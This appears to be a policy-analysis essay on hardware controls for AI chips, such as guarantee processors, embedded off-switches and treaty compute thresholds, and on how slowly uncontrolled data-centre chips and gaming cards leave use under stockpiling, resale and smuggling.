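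Aarne and Petrie think governments can tolerate some uncontrolled inference on exempt cards because organisations with more computing power will stay ahead. By the time a capability reaches small users, the leading organisations should have had stronger models for some time and used them to build defences.

This works only if the defences spread quickly. The most capable models are about a year ahead of those that fit on a gaming card, by Epoch AI's last comparison. That may be long enough to find and repair flaws in widely used software, but many hospitals and small firms run software that is several years out of date. Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of computing power might still be a serious threat. Even then, they expect restrictions on new cards to do little while people can use old ones, though this argument weakens as the old cards wear out.

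They also suggest a cheaper measure, a small tax on consumer chips that can run any software or have very fast connections. Buyers who only wanted to play games would have a reason to choose something like a console, which makes it hard to run arbitrary programs. Over time there would be fewer cards suitable for language models. But people who wanted to run models could pay the tax, so it would do more to prevent stockpiling than to stop a determined individual.

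Others want much stricter limits on AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would cover any cluster of chips with a capacity of 16 H100 equivalents, a threshold chosen to exclude most household and personal use.

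*Article V Chip Consolidation* uses the same threshold. It is a draft treaty article with commentary, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by two MIRI researchers. It would consolidate clusters above that size in monitored facilities. According to the commentary, the threshold fits the draft's limits on training. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 10²² operations a week.

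Sixteen H100 equivalents is about 40 RTX 5090s or 320 RTX 3060s. One gaming card is far below that, as are two of the largest Macs pooled to run a trillion-weight model. Even a treaty meant to stop the development of superintelligence would therefore not restrict most local inference.

The case for including powerful consumer cards is that their capacity is close to that of data-centre chips. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. This is about right for recent gaming cards, but an H100 is roughly 20 times as fast as an RTX 3060, and the gap is wider for the many PCs without a graphics card. If an H100 equals 3 to 10 cards, a few dozen cards are enough for a cluster of the kind the treaty is meant to monitor. The commentary on Article V describes secret projects with undeclared chips as a significant challenge. Exempt cards would be an obvious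 source of such chips. Nvidia also sells desktop cards specifically for AI, and a definition based on performance could easily include them.

This is a good argument for limiting how many new cards can work together. Petrie and colleagues list a maximum cluster size among the simple rules a chip could fall back on when its other permissions expire. The limit would be less effective against inference than against training, because cards that each hold a complete model can serve different users without being connected.

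The threshold of 16 H100s also allows a lot of inference. If each H100 served twenty users with a 70-billion-weight model at 90 tokens a second per user, a cluster of that size would produce up to 28,800 tokens a second. That is enough for 1,440 agents at 20 tokens a second each. A treaty to limit how much work people delegate to AI would need a lower threshold, which would also cover small businesses and some enthusiasts.

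### Makers outside the scheme

A rule about chip design works only if chipmakers follow it. Ansari notes that three companies dominated the manufacture of the most advanced chips in 2023: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. If their governments agreed on a design, most new high-end chips could include it. The Chinese government, however, is trying to end its dependence on these companies.

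Experts disagree about how close China is to self-sufficiency in chips. Ansari cites Belfield, who reports that most assessments put it years or even decades away, and Cheung, who finds that some Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also cites Yoon and colleagues, who use game theory to argue that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's own chip development.

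Chips for local inference don't have to match the latest accelerators. Nvidia's RTX 3090, which Samsung made with a process that was already behind the leading ones in 2020, has 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 936 GB/s. It can run a dense model with 32 billion 4-bit weights at no more than 58 tokens a second. A Chinese company that could make a similar card could sell it to anyone who wanted one without restrictions. Moore Threads, a Chinese designer, has sold a gaming card with 16 GB of memory since 2022.

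The Chinese government might join a scheme if it could be sure that the controls contained no American back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would check the same data in the same device, which would lock if their outputs differed. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent.

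Inspectors would also need to check that factories built the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in every thousand for detailed testing. If a factory produced n chips with a hidden flaw, the chance of testing at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is 1 per cent for ten flawed chips, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99 per cent for 5,000. Sampling could therefore expose a plot to equip a secret data centre, but not a small batch for a few people who want to run forbidden models.

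No technical measure would stop a country with its own factories from leaving the agreement and making uncontrolled chips again. Petrie and colleagues used a simple game-theory model to study when a state would prefer to stay. They conclude that an agreement could hold if a state that broke it had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that followed, if the race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if winning was no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. If losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0 and keeping the agreement is worth 1, breaking it is worth about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.01, so a state facing these figures would be nearly indifferent between staying and leaving.

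The calculation concerns a race to build the most powerful AI. A government that let its companies export uncontrolled gaming cards would gain revenue at much less risk to itself than if it joined that race, so fear of a catastrophe might not deter it.

### Privacy, abuse of power and failure

A guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the chip, including a user's prompts and the model's answers. Petrie and colleagues say their design would be open for anyone to inspect and would share only short conclusions, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit. A rule that the chip applies by itself needn't involve any report.

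David Dalrymple, who conceived the scheme, originally wanted even more privacy. The chip would have enforced every rule by itself, so no authority would have needed to know who owned it or where it was. He and his co-authors came to believe that early versions could not work this way, because flaws in the enclosures and software would make inspection visits necessary. Inspectors would then need a register of owners and addresses. This would be a modest requirement for data centres but a considerable intrusion if it extended to everyone with a gaming computer.

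Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be abused. Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve each rule, so that no government could use the system for its own political ends. *The Open-Weight Paradox* supports this shared control and treats guarantee processors as one layer of protection among several. Ansari adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, works with its members' consent and can't switch off their nuclear plants.

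Shared control protects states from one another better than it protects citizens from their governments. For example, several governments might all want to stop people from using uncensored models, and then none would have a reason to veto the others. The series also considers permanently permitting certain kinds of work, which would help. But the chip would have to reject any later rule that withdrew the permission, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could restrict future updates. They think chips that can prove what they have done but can't enforce anything would be safer. Such chips would give governments no new power to stop a computation, though they also couldn't block a model on their own.

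The remaining objection is that one failure could affect every chip. Ansari regards the guarantee processor as a single point of failure within the device, because an attacker who defeats it escapes all the rules at once. The embedded off-switch avoids this by using thousands of separate blocks, but they all still depend on the authoriser.

*Embedded Off-Switches* also proposes safeguards for the authoriser. As in the firmware scheme, several organisations would sign each licence. Different batches of chips would use different keys, which would limit the damage if a key were stolen. Backup copies of the keys would be kept in different places in case some were destroyed. Licences would last for days, which would allow time to repair a network or to deliver new licences by satellite or on a disk.

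Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but makes licensing more likely to fail. Suppose each of three signatories is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons. If all three have to sign, licensing fails about 3 per cent of the time. If any two are enough, it fails about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a thief still needs two keys.

In a political dispute, the failures would be related. MIRI's treaty would create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, that makes decisions unanimously. If a council like that controlled the licences, either government could stop renewals everywhere by refusing to sign. A data centre with several days of allowance left could keep working during negotiations, but graphics cards in home computers that had been switched off overnight would not work the next morning.

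## How long the replacement of old chips takes

A control built into new chips has almost no effect on the day they go on sale, because nearly every chip in use is still an old one. The effect grows as owners replace their hardware. How long that takes depends on when the new chips arrive, how long the old ones last and how fast the world adds computing power.

### A simple model

Suppose that controlled chips go on sale after a delay of L years, and that from then on makers sell no others. Old chips leave use at a steady rate and last T more years on average. If the total number of chips stays constant, the old ones' share of all devices after s years of controlled sales is:

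e^(−s/T)

Their share of computing capacity falls faster, because buyers keep adding more and faster chips. If total capacity grows at a continuous rate g, the share is the old capacity still working divided by the larger total:

e^(−s/T) ÷ e^(gs) = e^(−(g + 1/T)s)

For capacity that grows 2.5 times a year, g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or about 0.92. With T = 5, the old chips' shares are:

| Years of controlled sales | Share of devices | Share of capacity |
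|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 55% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.001% |

Old chips fall to 10 per cent of devices after 11.5 years of controlled sales, but to 10 per cent of capacity after 2.1 years. If controlled chips take three years to reach the shops, these times rise to about 14.5 and 5 years. Of 100 million old graphics cards, about 37 million would still work after five years of controlled sales.

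The steady rate is a simplification. Suppose instead that every chip lasted exactly ten years and that owners had bought them at an even pace over the previous ten years. The average remaining life would still be five years, but the number in use would fall in a straight line, to half after five years and a tenth after nine. Real hardware probably follows a pattern somewhere between these two, so the model is least reliable for the last few per cent.

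### When controlled chips could go on sale

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that developing the controls would take 18 months to four years. Ansari adds another four years for enough chips to have them, so the whole process would take between five and a half and eight years. If work had started when CNAS published its estimate, it would finish between mid-2029 and early 2032, but no leading chip company appears to have begun. If work starts in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035.

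In the model, after four years of sales, old chips would make up about 1 per cent of data-centre capacity but still 45 per cent of devices. Four years is therefore ample time for data-centre capacity, but a far too optimistic estimate for gaming cards.

Ansari also warns that developing and spreading the controls could take about as long as a few companies continue to dominate advanced chipmaking. The model leaves out new uncontrolled chips from other makers, which might keep the uncontrolled share above 10 per cent indefinitely.

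Legislation can add to the delay. The December 2030 date for stronger mechanisms under the Chip Security Act suggests a delay of about four years for data-centre chips. Gaming cards would probably take longer, because current American proposals exclude most of them. Nvidia also releases a new generation of gaming cards only about every two years, so a control that missed one generation could not be included until the next.

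CNAS suggests introducing the controls in stages to get some protection earlier. Chip makers would start with firmware licences on exported chips. They would then add hardware that reveals tampering, which is enough where inspectors can visit, and make later generations of chips hard to tamper with.

CNAS also points out that a government could require the hardware in new chips long before using it, which may be the best way to shorten the wait. If makers put a dormant control in every chip from 2029 and a government first used it in 2034, 37 per cent of devices would lack it then, assuming the same five-year life. Buyers might object to a dormant control as strongly as to an active one, though, since whoever held the key could start using it at any time.

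### How long data-centre chips last

Evidence from supercomputers gives a wide range of service lives. Titan, an American machine with 18,688 graphics processors, ran from 2012 to 2019. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, its processors lasted 2.8 years on average before they failed. *GATE* also reports that replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years, but this must be a projection, because Titan closed less than three years after they were installed. The model assumes that 30 per cent of computing capacity wears out each year, which corresponds to a mean life of 3.3 years.

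Processors in France's Jean Zay supercomputer last longer. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, report that its operators use them intensively for five to six years, keeping them busy 85 to 94 per cent of the time, then move them to lighter work for several more years. Léobet and colleagues therefore spread the chips' manufacturing emissions over ten years.

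*Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (2025) treats five years as a typical lifespan for data-centre components, and considers lifespans of four to eight years for the T4, an older Nvidia card. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also assumes five years when calculating how many licences a chip would need. These figures are assumptions, but they fall between the lifespans observed on Titan and Jean Zay.

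Operators often replace chips that still work. *EcoServe* (2025) cites a study of another heavily used supercomputer, Cielo, in which memory errors did not become more common over five years. *EcoServe* recommends replacing graphics processors and the servers that hold them on different schedules, because the processors' energy efficiency improves much faster. A data centre with a limited power supply can do more work by replacing an old processor that would last for years, but a person who uses a card for an hour a day saves little electricity by replacing it.

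Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often research papers mention each chip, which gives an indication of how use changes with age. Mentions of the A100, launched in 2020, were almost unchanged from the year before, at 15,327. Those of the V100 (2017) fell by 34 per cent and those of the P100 (2016) by 36 per cent, while the K80 (2014) had nearly disappeared. This looks like several years of steady use followed by a rapid decline, rather than the model's constant rate. But a laboratory that stops using a chip may sell it, so the count is weak evidence of how many chips still work.

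### How long gaming cards last

If the number of cards in use is stable, their mean life equals the number in use divided by the number sold each year. With about 155 million desktop cards in use and 45 million sold a year, their mean life is 3.4 years. The estimate of cards in use may be too low, in which case the mean life would be longer.

Popular cards stay in use much longer. Nvidia launched the GTX 1060 in 2016, and it remained the most common card in Steam's survey of gamers until late 2022. The survey also doesn't count cards that owners have moved to a second computer or put in a drawer, and those cards could still run an AI model.

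Nvidia released regular gaming drivers for its GTX 900 cards from 2014 until late 2025. The end of driver support makes a card less attractive for new games but doesn't stop it from running language models.

### Windows 11 and the wait for TPM 2.0

Microsoft has had to wait for people to replace hardware that lacked a security feature. Windows 11 officially requires TPM 2.0, a security component that stores keys and can record which software a computer loaded at start-up. Microsoft began requiring TPM 2.0 in new Windows computers in July 2016, released Windows 11 five years later, and stopped regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

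Windows 11 also requires a supported processor, which excludes most computers designed before 2018. In 2023 the research firm Canalys estimated that about a fifth of PCs, or 240 million, would be unable to upgrade when support for Windows 10 ended. In November 2025 Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, said that about 500 million of the world's 1.5 billion PCs could not run Windows 11.

These estimates make it possible to test the model. Manufacturers had been selling compatible computers for almost eight years when support ended. If a fifth of PCs were still incompatible, the mean life was just under five years:

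7.8 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 4.8

If a third were incompatible, the figure was about seven years. Both figures are higher than the 3.4 years calculated for graphics cards. The comparison is rough because some shops kept selling older designs after 2018.

Clarke said that another 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but their owners hadn't upgraded. When Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, that version still accounted for about two-fifths of the web visits from Windows computers that the analytics firm StatCounter recorded. Microsoft offered home users another year of security updates, and hobbyists used tools that skipped the hardware check.

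Microsoft could offer people a free upgrade to Windows 11 and stop giving regular security fixes to those who refused. A government that wanted to restrict local models would have no comparable inducement, so replacement would depend mainly on when people wanted a new computer. But Microsoft's preparation also helped, because new computers had come with the component Windows 11 required since 2016, and many PCs were ready when it appeared.

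### How fast data-centre capacity grows

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In 2023, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations.

The model uses the growth rate of all chips in use, which can differ from the growth rate of sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the stock's growth should gradually approach that rate.

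AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for AI development published in 2025, projected that the stock of AI chips would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. That growth rate implies around 20 million at the start of 2026, somewhat more than the 15 million that Epoch AI counted. The two figures may not cover the same chips, but 2.25 is a reasonable low estimate of annual growth.

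Old chips lose their share of inference even faster. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as computing power, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips had grown 4.1 times a year. For an agreement about AI agents, the model should therefore use a growth rate above 2.5 times a year.

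### Results with these estimates

The table shows how many years of controlled sales it would take for old chips to fall to 10 per cent of capacity. The row with no growth also gives the result for a constant number of devices.

| Growth in capacity | T = 3 years | T = 5 years | T = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 1.5 times a year | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 2.25 times a year | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
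| 2.5 times a year | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 times a year | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4.6 times a year | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

When growth is rapid, the life of the chips has little effect on how long replacement takes. With growth of 2.5 times a year, lengthening chip life from three years to ten adds less than six months. The delay before the new chips go on sale has more effect, because each extra year of development delays replacement by a year. For devices, the life of the chips matters most, and it is uncertain by more than a decade.

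If work began in January 2027, the estimates would give these dates:

| Case | Delay | Life of old chips | Old chips fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, growing 3 times a year | 1.5 years | 3 years | early 2030 |
| Data-centre capacity, growing 2.25 times a year | 4 years | 10 years | mid-2033 |
| Gaming cards, short life | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | spring 2036 |
| Gaming cards, long life | 4 years | 7 years | early 2047 |

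The dates for gaming cards are optimistic in one respect, since they assume every new card would have the control from the first day. Makers would probably introduce it one model at a time and sell off their remaining stock of cards without it.

### Shortages and stockpiling

The 2026 memory shortage has made new hardware more expensive, which gives owners a reason to keep their old hardware longer. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on graphics cards yet, but the model gives an idea of its possible size. If yearly sales of desktop cards fell from 45 million to 35 million while the number in use stayed the same, the mean life of a card would rise from 3.4 to 4.4 years. Old cards would then take about ten years instead of eight to fall to 10 per cent of devices.

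People may also buy uncontrolled chips while they still can. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American restrictions. Two months later, the United States tightened its rules.

The effect on the totals would be modest. Suppose that sales of desktop cards doubled in the last year before controlled cards appeared, adding 45 million to the 240 million graphics cards in use. With T = 5, this would delay the fall to 10 per cent by about ten months:

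5 × ln(285 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.86 years

When data-centre capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, chips bought in the previous year make up about 60 per cent of it. Doubling the last year's purchases would mean a delay of about five months. Chip makers probably couldn't supply that many, because demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI.

Stockpiling matters more if the aim is to stop individuals, because the people most determined to run a forbidden model would be the most likely to buy chips early. An unused card also lasts longer than one in daily use. A government could try to prevent a rush to buy by announcing the rule late, but chip makers need years of notice to change their designs.

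### Resale and old chips that still pay

A chip that leaves a data centre may go to an owner whom regulators would find much harder to reach. Nvidia's Tesla P40, a server card from 2016 with 24 GB of memory, sold second-hand for less than $200 in 2023, and hobbyists bought it to run language models. With a memory bandwidth of 347 GB/s, it can run a dense model with 32 billion 4-bit weights at up to about 22 tokens a second. If large companies replace their accelerators every five years and sell the old ones, the uncontrolled chips could pass from a few known owners to thousands of unknown ones. A rule that made companies destroy or register retired chips would be easier to enforce than a rule for later buyers.

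Smuggling has the same effect. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons.

Old chips can be worth running long after better ones appear. An RTX 3090 at full load uses about 8.4 kWh a day, which costs $1.68 at 20 cents per kWh. If it ran the dense 32-billion-weight model at 35 tokens a second, about 60 per cent of the card's ceiling, it would produce 3 million tokens a day, and the electricity would cost about 56 cents per million. A commercial service might offer a better model for a similar price, but someone the service had refused could not use it.

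*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to countries, arguing that chips a quarter as efficient as the best are still worth using for inference where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. The calculation leaves out the price of the chips, a serious omission for new hardware but a minor one for chips already paid for.

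The control itself could therefore raise T. If new chips block some kinds of work, old chips that can still do it become more valuable, and their owners have more reason to repair them. A government could offer to buy the old cards, which would cost $30 billion for 100 million cards at $300 each. But people who wanted to run forbidden models would be the least willing to sell, and if owners sold 95 per cent of the cards, 5 million would remain.

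### Whether controlling new chips is enough

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes argues that old chips limit hardware controls but do not make them useless. He compares the problem with the phase-out of leaded petrol in many countries and of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. CFCs are gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and that damage the ozone layer. In both cases, governments set stricter standards for new products and accepted that old ones would remain in use for years. Gomes concludes that a control needs to cover only new computing power, because the uncontrolled share will then decline. He is writing about data-centre chips and adds that smuggling would remain a risk.

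Unlike graphics cards, the equipment affected by earlier bans often needed more of the banned product. A leaking air conditioner needed new gas and a car needed petrol every week, so governments could put pressure on owners by restricting the supply. A graphics card needs only electricity and a model its owner has already downloaded. The nearest equivalent to restricting supply would be to release new models only in encrypted form, but existing models would remain available.

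Another difference is that an old graphics card can do more each year because developers keep improving small models, while old refrigerators didn't become more harmful as they aged. The comparison therefore needs to be tested separately for a government that wants to limit the total amount of AI work and for one that wants to stop any single user.

### Limiting total AI work

Gomes's argument is strongest when applied to total data-centre capacity. If that capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, old chips will make up a tenth of it after about two years of controlled sales and less than 1 per cent after a little over four. A regulator that controlled the new chips would therefore soon control nearly all capacity.

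However, a falling share doesn't mean that the uncontrolled capacity is small. During a three-year delay, total capacity would grow to almost 16 times today's level, and every chip would still be uncontrolled. After five more years, with T = 5, the old chips would still have this much capacity, measured in multiples of today's total:

2.5³ × e^(−5/5) ≈ 5.7

Once controlled sales began, the old chips would take almost 14 years to fall to today's total. If an agreement aimed to hold AI work at the 2026 level, these chips alone could exceed the limit until the 2040s.

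The old chips' share also falls rapidly only if total capacity keeps growing, which the agreement might be trying to stop. If governments froze total capacity on the day controlled chips went on sale, the old chips' share would take 11.5 years to fall to 10 per cent, the same as for devices. The new chips could still be switched on or off as the agreement required, but there would be fewer of them.

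Governments therefore shouldn't rely on replacement alone. They could inspect the old data-centre chips, require new firmware or make owners retire them early. This is practical because a few companies own most AI computing power. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. It also estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of that computing power.

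If the five companies' old chips were under direct supervision when controlled sales began, only 29 per cent of capacity would be uncontrolled. That share would fall to 10 per cent in about one year instead of two. The remaining owners would be harder to supervise, and some might buy old chips from the large companies unless the agreement also restricted resale.

Gaming cards would become important only if an agreement sharply reduced how much work data centres could do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research by Sastry and colleagues, who expect people without access to the best chips to try to use larger numbers of weaker ones.

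### Stopping any single user

Replacement is much too slow to stop an individual, who needs only one working card. In the model, about 14 million of 100 million old cards are still in use after ten years of controlled sales. A million would remain after 23 years, though that figure comes from the least reliable part of the model.

Better small models make the problem worse. Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability needs a 24 GB card when controlled cards go on sale, and that developers halve the memory needed every year. This is much slower than Ahmad Osman's forecast for GLM-5.2, which implies a thirteenfold reduction in about 18 months. With T = 5 and the estimated number of cards of each size in November 2026, the result is:

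| Years of controlled sales | Memory the model needs | Old cards still working, 8 to 24 GB | Old cards that can run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 GB | 181 million | 6 million |
| 1 | 12 GB | 148 million | 79 million |
| 2 | 6 GB | 121 million | 121 million |
| 5 | 6 GB or less | 67 million | 67 million |
| 10 | 6 GB or less | 24 million | 24 million |

In two years, a third of the old cards leave use, but the number that can run the model rises twentyfold from 6 million. It doesn't fall back to 6 million for about 17 years. If models stopped shrinking, the number would instead fall to about 2 million in the first five years. Progress in small models can easily outweigh the loss of old cards, at least for a while.

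Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months on tests of cyber skills, where misuse is a concern. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, is far too large for a gaming card, but AI would progress for several more years before old cards disappeared, even on the shortest timeline.

So far, the spread of these models has not produced an obvious rise in cybercrime. American adults polled by Epoch AI and Ipsos were no more likely to report a cyber incident in September 2026 than in June. The polls were only three months apart, and their results don't establish which incidents involved AI or whether the attacker used a local model. But if the danger grows slowly, governments and companies will have more time to repair software and improve other defences while uncontrolled cards remain in use.
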